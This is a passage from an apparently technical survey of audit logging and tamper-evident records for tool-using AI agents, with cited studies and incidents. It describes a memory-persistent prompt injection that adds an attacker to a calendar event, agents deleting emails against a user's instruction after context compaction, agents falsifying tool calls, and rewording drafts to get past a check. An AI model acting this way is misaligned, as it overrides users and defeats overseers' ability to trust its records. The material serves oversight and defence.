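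| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the office needs in its log | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The email's recipient, text and outcome | Action coverage rate and record fidelity |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The refused attempt, the retry and the approval | Share of phases that the log captures |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Every field that a rule refers to | Share of rules decidable from the log |
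| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the employee to the mail service | Share of actions with a complete chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later edits | Level of protection, from none to digital signatures |

Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that an auditor can recover, measured only for actions that have a log entry. If an agent sends ten emails and the log describes one perfectly but omits the other nine, fidelity is 1 and coverage, the share of actions logged, is 0.1. An operator who reports only one of the two numbers can therefore hide a serious gap.

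To illustrate lifecycle coverage, suppose the office run has four phases: gathering information, a refused attempt to send, a wait for approval, and sending. A log of only successful calls records the first and last. Nian and colleagues also add up the steps or time in the missing phases, because a missing phase may contain one step or a thousand.

If a log has no approval entry for a sent email, an auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the email or nobody recorded the approval. A harness can reduce this ambiguity by writing "approval: none" instead of leaving the field blank, because the explicit entry is evidence of a violation.

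Most of these measures are hard to calculate for a live system. To calculate action coverage, someone has to know which actions are missing from the log, which usually means running a test with known actions or comparing the log with another system's. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no guidance on how high each score should be. The share of decidable rules is more practical because a developer can estimate it from the record format before the agent runs.

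### How one missing field limits an audit

Nian and colleagues restrict this measure to structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule π needs, and let *S* be the steps that could supply them. For a rule about approving emails, *S* contains the emails and the approvals. Their proposition is that if any one field in *F* is missing from the entries for every step in *S*, then the log *L* cannot settle the rule:

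∃*f* ∈ *F* such that *f* ∉ fields(*s*, *L*) for all *s* ∈ *S* ⇒ π(*L*) = undecidable

The proof is short. To decide the rule, an auditor needs every field in *F* from somewhere in the relevant entries. If none of them contains *f*, combining them doesn't supply it, so the auditor is missing a field the rule requires. Nian's group calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the meaning of a required field. It is useful because it holds for any number of entries.

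Suppose the office has these ten rules:

| | Rule | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A colleague must approve every email to a customer | **Approval identifier**, order of events |
| 2 | The approver cannot be the employee who set the task | **Approval identifier**, both identities |
| 3 | Each approval covers one email | **Approval identifier**, number of uses |
| 4 | The text sent must match the text approved | **Approval identifier**, both texts |
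| 5 | Emails go only to the address in the customer's record | Recipient, contents of the record |
| 6 | The agent reads only the records its task requires | Arguments, task |
| 7 | The agent queries the outside service at most five times per run | Tool name, run identifier |
| 8 | The agent sends nothing between 20:00 and 07:00 | Time |
| 9 | The agent retries a refused email at most once | Mediator's decision, link to the earlier attempt |
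| 10 | The agent uses only tools on the approved list | Tool name, list in force |

If the log has no approval identifiers, the first four rules are undecidable, and the share of decidable rules is at most 6/10. Rule 8 also requires times and rule 9 requires recorded refusals, so if the log lacks both of these too, the share is at most 4/10. Adding an approval identifier field to the record format would make up to four more rules decidable.

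This score counts all rules equally, so an operator should be careful with it. The four undecidable rules here are the ones most relevant to the complaint. The office could also raise its score from 0.6 to 0.8 by adding ten trivial rules about tool names, without learning anything more about the email.

The proposition also depends on the field being necessary. If a complete log contains no emails, the agent obeyed rule 1, and the auditor needs no approval records to confirm it. The missing field may also exist elsewhere, such as in a separate system where colleagues give their approval. The converse of the proposition is false. If the agent sent five emails and only one entry has an approval identifier, the field appears in the log, but the auditor still can't check the other four emails.

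Even a score of 10/10 might not settle the complaint. The recipient objected that the email disclosed information the company should have withheld, and this can't be checked mechanically from any recorded field. Nian and colleagues list rules of this kind as an open problem. The office can at least store the full text of the email so that a person can read it and judge.

### A record of the customer email

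A record that covers all ten rules might look like this, with the drafts and results stored separately:

```
run 118    on behalf of employee 88
           agent: office-agent, version 12    rules: version 7
           task: answer the complaint from customer 4471

13:58:05   call_12   read_record     customer = 4471
           allowed
           result: customer record; readers: staff, customer 4471

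13:59:20   call_13   query_service   account = 4471
           allowed
           result: status text; source: outside service; untrusted

14:00:02   call_15   send_email      to = customer@example.com
                                     body = draft A
           refused: draft contains internal notes
           approval: none            nothing sent

14:00:40   call_17   send_email      to = customer@example.com
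                                     body = draft B
           retry of call_15          held for approval

14:02:08   ap_52     approval        by employee 61, for call_17
           shown: recipient and full text of draft B
           uses allowed: 1

14:02:10   call_17   released        under ap_52, use 1 of 1
14:02:11   call_17   result          accepted by mail server
```

The entry for `call_15` records an email that was never sent. The investigator can compare draft A with draft B to see whether the agent removed the internal notes or only reworded them to get past the check. The approval entry includes what employee 61 saw on the screen, because a colleague who saw only the words "send email?" approved much less than one who saw the full draft. The log also includes the version of the rules, because the office may have changed them since.

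Many developers already collect some of this through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the data programs produce about how they run. A trace is made up of spans, each of which describes one operation and has a start and end time. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes that developers can attach to spans from language models and agents. The project has since moved these attribute conventions to a separate repository, but the published list gives a good idea of their purpose.

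| In the office record | In OpenTelemetry's list |
|---|---|
| Tool name, call identifier and arguments | Yes |
| Result | Yes, for calls that succeed |
| The agent's identity and version | Yes |
| The messages the model read and wrote | Yes |
| The employee the agent acted for | No |
| The mediator's decision and its reason | No |
| The approval, the approver and the number of uses | No |
| The link between a retry and the refused attempt | No |
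| Where each piece of text came from and who may read it | No |

If the office recorded only the listed attributes, it would have a good record of the text the agent wrote but a poor record of whether anyone had authorized it. *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, TinyFish's commentary on the conventions, attributes this gap to their being written for developers tracing bugs rather than for auditors.

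Developers can fill this gap by adding their own attributes to OpenTelemetry, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest sending their more detailed records through the same tracing systems. But if every company invents its own name for an approval, no general tool can check approvals across companies. The conventions are also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a guide by the software vendor TrueFoundry, they now cover memory operations, and the project still marks them as in development.

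### What happened when researchers replayed existing logs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well existing records support rules about approval and timing. Without rerunning any agents, they fed recorded runs from three public collections of agent safety tests to MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules. Each of their five main rules required an earlier approval for a risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending something.

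The researchers found explicit approvals in very few records: none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 attack sequences from STAC, and 2 of 571 records from R-Judge. All three collections recorded the order of the calls but had no real timestamps.

If the record contains no approvals, the rule that a payment needs an earlier approval flags every payment. The five rules together caught 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC sequences, but they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). On AgentDojo's banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking tasks involve payments too. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of risky keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

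They then measured the effect of recording one extra field. A second rule flagged only payments to an account that had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this cut the number of harmless banking runs flagged from 11 of 25 to 6, but it also lowered the share of successful attacks caught from 79.2% to 70.0%. The number of harmless runs is small, but the same change also reduced false alarms in a larger pool of 700 harmless banking runs from many models.

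The researchers had to write their own logs to test rules about time. One rule allowed an agent to export data only if somebody had consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one made 48 hours after. Because the logs were invented, this was a demonstration rather than a measurement, but it shows that whether an action complies with a rule can depend on its timestamp alone.

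The approvals were missing because no one can approve anything in AgentDojo. The user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so an approval field would have stayed empty in all 6,899 runs. By contrast, the rules of τ-bench, a customer-service test, require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 τ-bench runs and found that the user explicitly gave permission before the change in 52.5% of them.

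Those permissions were ordinary sentences in a conversation, however, and none of τ-bench's 26 tools recorded an approval. A company whose staff type "yes, go ahead" to an agent similarly has the evidence somewhere in a transcript, but a program can't check rule 1 until the harness records that approval as an entry tied to a particular call.

The study is weak evidence about what companies record, because all of these collections came from researchers who wanted to measure attacks or task success and had little reason to store approvals or times. It does show that public logs suitable for testing an approval rule are hard to find.

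Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for each event:

- the time, the session, the actor, the tool and the type of action
- the object acted on and the recipient
- the source of the information and how far to trust it
- the approval identifier
- the state before and after the action

These would make most of the office's rules decidable, but not rule 9, on retrying refused emails, because the list has no field for the mediator's decision or for a link between attempts.

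### What tool calls leave out

A log can describe every tool call perfectly and still not explain why the agent made one. The model decides what to do from the text in its prompt, and the harness keeps changing that text. Shah and Kathrotia call each movement of information within an agent system a state transfer, and they list eight kinds:

- observations, which bring tool results and other outside content into the prompt
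- assembling the prompt from rule files, tool descriptions and stored memories
- compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary
- writing to long-term memory
- consolidation, which merges stored memories
- actions
- rollback to an earlier state
- delegation to a sub-agent

Ordinary tool-call logs record the agent's actions and, if they keep results, much of what it observed. The other transfers can let in unchecked content, lose information during a rewrite, or restore only part of an earlier state, even when every tool call looks normal.

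#### A constraint lost in a summary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison quotes her as adding, "don't action until I tell you to." The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue reported that the agent lost the instruction in the process. It then tried to delete emails and ignored repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*.

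Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a similar instruction and a large inbox, let the harness compact the history once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, and then told the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

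The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%). Losing the instruction seems to explain most of the deletions but not all. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

In a broader test by Wang and colleagues, compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such constraints. The researchers had inserted most of these constraints into long conversations themselves, but even the best method kept only 28.6% of the 126 constraints they found in real software requests. A separate program that extracted constraints and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90% in the main tests.

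A log of tool calls from one of these sessions would contain a series of valid delete commands. If it also held the user's messages, a reviewer could see that the agent had broken an instruction, but might conclude that the model had read the instruction and ignored it, even if compaction had removed it. To let the reviewer tell the difference, the harness has to record which constraints were in force before each compaction, which ones survived it, and where to find the original history. The repair depends on the cause, since a better model may not help if the instruction never reaches it. A mediator that required approval for every deletion would have protected the emails whether the model ignored the instruction or never received it.

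#### An injected note that reaches a later session

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack that spans two sessions. An attacker publishes a document with a hidden instruction. A user gives the document to an agent and asks an innocent question about it, and the agent saves the instruction to its long-term memory as a rule. In the second session, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event. The agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which exposes the details of the meeting.

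The log of the second session would contain a normal request and a normal call to create an event, with one extra attendee. The document wouldn't be in that log, because the agent read it in an earlier session. An investigator can trace the event back to the document only if the harness recorded which memories it put in the prompt and where each came from.

Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a company must keep the history behind a memory for as long as it keeps the memory. If the company deletes its transcripts after 30 days but keeps the agent's memories for a year, an investigator could find a suspicious rule in memory during the last eleven months and be unable to find out who wrote it.

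Such attacks could also come from an add-on rather than an instruction hidden in a document. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found an add-on that told the agent to edit `MEMORY.md`, a file that affects its behavior in future sessions. They do not claim that this add-on was malicious, but a malicious one could give the same instruction. In a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, Chen and colleagues found that research on protecting long-term memory was still weak.

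#### Text that survives a rollback

A complete copy of every prompt may not be enough either. The server that runs a model can avoid repeating work by storing intermediate results from text it has already processed in a KV cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers rolled an agent back to an earlier state but left this cache in place. The discarded text was no longer in the request, but it still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25.

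A company that runs its own model server can include identifiers for both the restored files and the cache in its record of the rollback, so that a program can check that they match. A company that rents access to a commercial model usually can't see the cache, and Shah and Kathrotia advise it to record the cache's state as unknown.

### A comparison of three kinds of log

In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, reported a test of how much these extra records help. They built a harness that writes a record at all eight kinds of transfer and produced 240 runs of several steps each. Half of the runs were harmless, though they included approved high-risk actions, compactions and rollbacks. The other 120 contained deliberate faults, 20 of each of these kinds:

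- an injected instruction with a false label about its source
- a user's constraint lost in compaction
- a memory that lost the limits on its use when the harness merged it with others
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or used untrusted data

They then compared how well an auditor could detect the faults and find the step that caused each one.

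| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Causal step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans produced so many false alarms because they held no lasting record of approvals, which made approved actions look unauthorized. The same problem led MonPoly to flag 29.3% of harmless runs in the replay study. Adding a language model to check for lost constraints raised detection from 91.7% to 98.3%, because simple text matching missed cases where a summary had lost a constraint by paraphrasing it.

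Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields from the full records to see which ones mattered most for finding the causal step:

- Without the links that trace each piece of text back to its source, success fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.
- Without the approvals and cache identifiers, it fell to 65.0%.
- Without the lists of what each rewrite kept and dropped, it fell to 83.3%.

A developer who can add only one group of fields should probably add the links if the main worry is injected text and corrupted memories. Approvals would be the better choice for the office's ten rules.

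The exact percentages don't apply to other settings, because they depend on the mix of faults. The tool-only log detected 20 of 120 faulty runs (16.7%), the score of a log that catches one kind of fault and misses the other five. If most failures in a real company involved an obviously forbidden call, the tool-only log would do much better. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults to match the transfers that their records cover. They also built the harness and set up the logs they compared it with.

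The experiment used no live workloads, and the paper acknowledges that real systems need a broader evaluation. Real failures may be messier than planted ones and may have several causes. There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.5%, using the approximate upper bound of 3/*n*. The experiment is still good evidence that a log of tool calls can miss whole classes of failure, because several of the planted faults left no trace in the calls.

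### What the records cost

The extra records are small. Across 20,000 test operations, Shah and Kathrotia found that records averaged 524 bytes, ranging from 421 for an observation to 711 for an action. Writing a record typically took 12 to 22 millionths of a second, or about 82 for a compaction. These times exclude checks that call a language model, which take far longer.

This average supports their estimate of half a terabyte a day for a million long runs, or about 190 terabytes a year. A company with that many runs can probably afford the storage. The office agent, with perhaps a few hundred short runs, would need well under a gigabyte a day.

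These figures cover identifiers, labels and hashes, but not the text, and the space the text takes depends on how the harness stores it. Suppose a run makes 100 calls to the model while its prompt grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, at roughly four bytes per token. Storing each piece of text once takes about 0.4 megabytes. Storing the whole prompt again at every call takes about 20 megabytes, because the harness saves the early text up to 100 times. At a million runs a day, the daily totals are about 0.4 and 20 terabytes. This is a good reason to keep one copy of each text and have the records point to it.

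Separating the text from the records also helps with privacy. The full record of the office email contains a customer's details, and more people may need to see that the agent sent an email than need to read it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping full text in an encrypted or access-restricted store. For fixed identifiers, they suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Anyone could recover a customer number from an ordinary hash by hashing every possible number and looking for the match.

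A hash cannot replace text that an auditor needs to read. If the office kept only a hash of draft B, the investigator could confirm that a copy supplied by the customer was genuine, but could not recover the email if the customer had deleted it. The office should keep the full text of anything the agent sends, along with the drafts its mediator refused. It can store less of what the agent looks up, but only where the source keeps old versions, because a customer's record may change before anyone asks what the agent read.

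## Protecting the log against alteration and omission

The office log lists employee 61 as the colleague who approved the email. If employee 61 can edit the log, or if the company would rather blame somebody else, the investigator needs a way to tell whether that entry is the original. An entry may also be missing because somebody deleted it or the harness never wrote it.

### Who might falsify a log

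An agent might damage its own log innocently, for example by deleting files to free up space, or because a prompt injection tells it to. It might also falsify tool calls on purpose, as some agents did in the OpenAI incident. An intruder who breaks into the machines of the operator, the company that runs the agent, may want to remove the evidence. The operator may want to alter the log to avoid paying compensation, and it usually controls the machines, the passwords and the log.

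The agent should have no write access to stored records. It should not even be able to add entries, because it could then record an approval that nobody gave. The mediator or harness therefore needs an account that the agent's scripts cannot access. This is ordinary practice in computer security. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that covers separation of duties and the protection of audit information. The log should also be on a different machine from the agent's code, since an agent that gains administrator rights on a machine can change the permissions there.

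None of this helps when the operator is suspected of tampering, because the operator decides who has write access. Protecting the log from its operator requires an outside party to hold evidence that the operator cannot change. Most of the techniques below make that evidence small enough to be practical.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log from level 0, where people can change entries without detection, to level 3. A level 1 log is append-only, so the storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. This prevents many accidents, but whoever runs the storage can usually replace the log, and an outsider who receives a copy cannot tell whether it matches the original.

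Level 2 adds a hash chain. With each record *r*ᵢ, the logger stores a hash computed from that record and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash, so each hash fixes the contents of every record up to that point.

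Suppose the office log has three records. (Real hashes are usually 32 bytes long, so this example uses short made-up ones.)

```
r1   call_15   refused                      h1 = 3f9a
r2   ap_52     approval by employee 61      h2 = b207
r3   call_17   released under ap_52         h3 = 58ce
```

Employee 61 changes the second record to name employee 70. A checking program then recomputes the hashes in order. The first hash matches, but the second is now e41d instead of b207, so the program reports a mismatch at the second record.

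Employee 61 could replace the stored *h*₂ with e41d. The program would then combine e41d with the third record and get 0c76 instead of 58ce. If employee 61 replaces that hash too, the whole chain verifies again. A computer can do this for a long chain in seconds, so a chain alone doesn't stop somebody who can rewrite all of it. Protecting the whole log therefore depends on protecting a copy of one short string, the final hash. If a customer's lawyer had kept a copy of 58ce, the edit would be obvious because the new chain would end in a different hash.

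The chain can cover hashes of the records' contents instead of the contents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' calls, does this so that it can erase old personal data and still verify the chain.

### Signatures

At level 3, the logger signs its entries or batches of them. Producing a digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Employee 61 could still recompute the hashes but could not sign the new ones. Aegis, the firewall described earlier, signs its records this way.

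Nian and colleagues treat level 3 as the strongest because a third party can verify the records without relying on the original system. This verification shows who signed the records, but an operator who holds the key can still rewrite the log, sign it again, and present the new version as the only one. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, has separate monitoring programs hold the keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. This makes the keys much harder to steal or misuse, though an outsider still has to trust that the operator set up the monitoring properly.

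### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for proving a single fact to an outsider. If a customer holds the chain's latest hash and the company wants to show them that the approval is in the chain, it would have to supply every later record, including those about other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The logger hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which is called the root. For four records:

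root = *H*( *H*(*H*(*r*₁) ‖ *H*(*r*₂)) ‖ *H*(*H*(*r*₃) ‖ *H*(*r*₄)) )

To prove that *r*₃ is in the tree, the company supplies *r*₃, *H*(*r*₄), and the combined hash of the first two records. The customer hashes *r*₃, combines the hash with the other two values, and checks that the result equals the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it does not reveal the text of the other records.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A million records need 20 levels, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes

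20 × 32 = 640 bytes

Handing over a million records of half a kilobyte each would take about 500 megabytes.

A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that RFC 9162, a specification for public logs, defines both kinds of proof.

### Publishing the root

If somebody deletes the third record from the office log, the remaining two still form a valid chain, and any signature the logger made on *h*₂ is still valid. The log now contains a record of the approval but not of the sent email. An operator who wants to deny sending the email might delete the record for this reason.

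To expose this deletion, an outside party must hold a hash that covers the missing record. The operator can send the latest hash or root to a customer, an auditor or a public log at regular intervals. After each publication, nobody can change or delete the earlier records without contradicting the published value. The newest records remain exposed until the next publication, and the longest exposure is roughly

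window = records per publication × average time between records

If the office agent produces 3,000 records a day, publishing after every 100 would leave an average of about 48 minutes between publications, and much longer at night. The company could instead publish on a timer or immediately after each email. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests publishing after every privileged action where the risk is high, but only at the end of each mission in a simulator.

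An operator planning to falsify a record could also delay publication. Outsiders therefore have to watch for missing publications as well as mismatched ones.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these techniques and measure what each one adds. Every record in their system has eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
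- the rules that the system checked
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had used
- the versions of the code
- who had delegated the task

They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because the companies that provide models may prohibit logging it.

The recorder chains the records, builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100, and then links the batches. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the system publishes

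*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

on a public blockchain. The records' contents stay off the blockchain. The recorder can encrypt each record's contents with its own key, so that an auditor investigating three records out of a thousand can read only those three.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two. Their verification program detected the following shares:

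| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's one failure in ten was at the final record, because no later hash depends on it. The Merkle trees avoided this failure because the 10,000 records divided exactly into batches of 100, so the recorder had already computed a root for the last batch. A log that stopped in the middle of a batch would have no root covering its newest records. Only publication exposed a second version of the log, because each version was internally consistent.

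Recording an event took a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, compared with 20 millionths and 272 bytes for a plain log. Events that closed a batch took about 30 thousandths of a second because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction. At one event per second, publishing every 100 events leaves a window of 100 seconds between publications. The researchers estimated that this would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Publishing every ten events on the cheaper network would cost about $23 and cut the window to ten seconds.

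The main tests used synthetic workloads. The group also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, but these contained only 38 events and were used only to measure overhead. The detection rates mostly confirm that the mathematics works as expected. They are little guide to how well the system would handle stolen keys, software bugs or attacks other than those tested.

Many operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say that a public log or timestamping service may be simpler for parties who can agree on one. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organizations that have not agreed in advance on whom to trust.

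### Unaltered records that are false or incomplete

An intruder who takes over the recorder's machine cannot change records published before the break-in without detection, but can write false ones from then on, which the recorder will hash and sign like any others. The recorder will also hash and sign a mail tool's false report that it sent an email, and the signature proves only that nobody has changed the report since.

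*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. Even if the log entry is genuine, it doesn't show that anyone authorized the email as the firm's policy required.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that signing an operator's own log cannot establish that the log is complete. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In a second case, it also sends a third without approval, and its operator leaves that email out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so a method that reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. If it reports that every email had approval, it is wrong in the second case, and if it reports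 that some email did not, it is wrong in the first. It can avoid both errors only by reporting that the log is not enough to decide.

One authentic violation refutes the firm's claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation. In practice, that evidence is a second record that the agent's operator does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway run by another team. In another of the group's examples, the agent's signed log contains three emails and the gateway's log contains four. The extra email might have bypassed the agent's log, its entry might have gone missing, or a person might have sent it from the same account.

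Zhao and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

The service that receives an agent's request can also provide the second record. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service signs a receipt for each action. An owner can verify every receipt but cannot tell from the receipts alone whether any are missing. One suggested remedy is to send each receipt to several independent logs, so that suppressing it would require the operators of all the logs to collude.

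### The Microsoft 365 Copilot gap

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, sometimes used a file without the expected audit entry. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that this could happen by chance, and that a user could cause it deliberately without technical skill. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that the audit event did not record the file's name.

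Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below its highest rating, and fixed it on August 17, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. It did not give the flaw a CVE, the public identifier used to track security flaws. Korman says Microsoft first explained the decision by saying that customers did not have to take any action, and later by saying that the flaw was not rated critical. Microsoft also told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so some companies' logs may have had gaps for a year.

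A hash chain would not have helped, because it would only have protected an entry that lacked the file name. There was also no obvious second entry to check, because the log by design records a file read through Copilot as a Copilot event and not as an ordinary file access by the user. A customer could have discovered the gap by having Copilot read a test file in various ways and looking for its name in the log. Office 365 for IT Pros ran this kind of test after the fix and found the files listed.

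A log that passes a test for omissions can later start omitting events. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed but its logs omitted, including switching off the recording of an agent's conversations. Microsoft fixed the logging, and all four appeared when Datadog tested them in October 2025. In November two were missing again. By March 2026 Datadog was still seeing the problem, and Microsoft's engineers were still unable to reproduce it.

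### Sequence numbers and end markers

Numbering the entries can reveal some omissions. If a log runs 41, 42, 44, entry 43 is missing. The mediator should number each call on arrival, because if the logger numbers entries as it writes them, a call that never reaches the logger leaves no gap. *HANSARD* keeps a separate count for each monitored channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, but has no count for unmonitored channels.

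Numbering entries doesn't reveal whether any are missing from the end, since a log that stops at entry 42 looks complete even if entries 43 and 44 once existed. An end marker helps with this. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) presents K-Veritas, a system for recording experiments. A server signs a record at the start of each session, and a signed seal marks the end. If a session has no seal, it is still running, it has crashed, or the end of its log is missing.

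Nian and colleagues suggest similar markers for each phase of a run. If the office log marked the start and end of the approval phase, an auditor could more easily tell whether a missing approval was never requested or just never recorded. Doing this reliably is still an open problem.

An analyst with two incomplete logs can also estimate how many actions are in neither. The method, capture-recapture, is one that biologists use to count animals. If one log has *a* actions, another has *b*, and *m* appear in both, the simplest estimate of the total is *ab*/*m*. Suppose a gateway recorded 900 actions, a service recorded 800, and 720 appear in both. Together the logs contain 980 different actions, but the estimated total is

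900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

so about 20 are probably missing from both. This assumes that the two logs lose entries independently. A script that avoids both would not show up in the estimate at all.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested the idea on a system that lost records whenever its logging programs stopped and restarted. The estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. The study excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and if these count as failures, the method does not meet the study's own standard. The estimate also depends on six conditions, and the analyst cannot tell from the result when one of them fails. The method is therefore better suited to measuring accidental losses than to catching someone who is hiding actions.

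### Refusing to act when logging fails

A log is guaranteed to list every call that ran only if the mediator writes a record before it releases the call. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether this guarantee holds when parts of the system fail, using Oathpost, a mediator that saves each decision in a hash-chained database before answering the agent's software. If Oathpost can't save the decision, it returns an error, and the agent's software refuses the call if it is set to "closed".

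Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off the mediator and the services it relies on in 13 ways, five times each, while sending a steady stream of requests. A separate program compared the answers clients received with the records in the chain. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had exactly one record.

Shaw then changed one setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it was on disk. In five runs, crashes lost seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in each run. Every chain still passed verification, although the newest entries were missing, as if somebody had deleted them.

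The records don't show which calls ran. In the main test, 287 requests had a recorded decision but never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's deadline. Under the closed setting, those calls would not have run. The office log therefore has separate entries for releasing a call and for its result.

The drawback is that the agents stop when the log does, so an attacker who can fill the log's disk can halt the business. Recording also limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer organization could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. That rate is far more than the office agent needs but could be too low for a company with thousands of busy agents.

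Oathpost also has a setting that lets the call run and saves a gap marker, an entry noting that the call ran without a decision. This is the default, so an operator who wants calls refused has to change the setting. A sensible compromise would be to refuse emails and payments when logging fails but let the agent keep reading records and save gap markers for those calls. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that lets operators make this choice for each class of tool.

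Shaw assumed an honest operator and did not test calls that bypass the mediator. The experiment also omitted power failures, which could lose data that the database had treated as saved to disk.

### Recovering evidence when logs are missing

When an agent's own log is gone, investigators can use service and network records, as Hugging Face did after the 2026 intrusion. Sometimes only the text the agents wrote survives, perhaps because somebody pasted it into a report without their names.

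*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to mark such text in advance, called implicit execution tracing. Suppose one agent wrote the first half of the office email and another wrote the rest. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities its model uses to pick each token. An auditor with both keys scores short stretches of the text against each key and looks for the point where the better match switches from the first agent's key to the second's.

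In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Older marking methods assigned 74–84% correctly, and language models that guessed from the text alone assigned at most 32% correctly.

It was much less accurate at finding the agent responsible for a failure. After the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts, three existing methods found that agent in 0–4.2% of cases without the marks and 21.5–24.5% with them. The marks helped even less in finding the step where things went wrong, raising the success rate from 3–10% to 4–15%.

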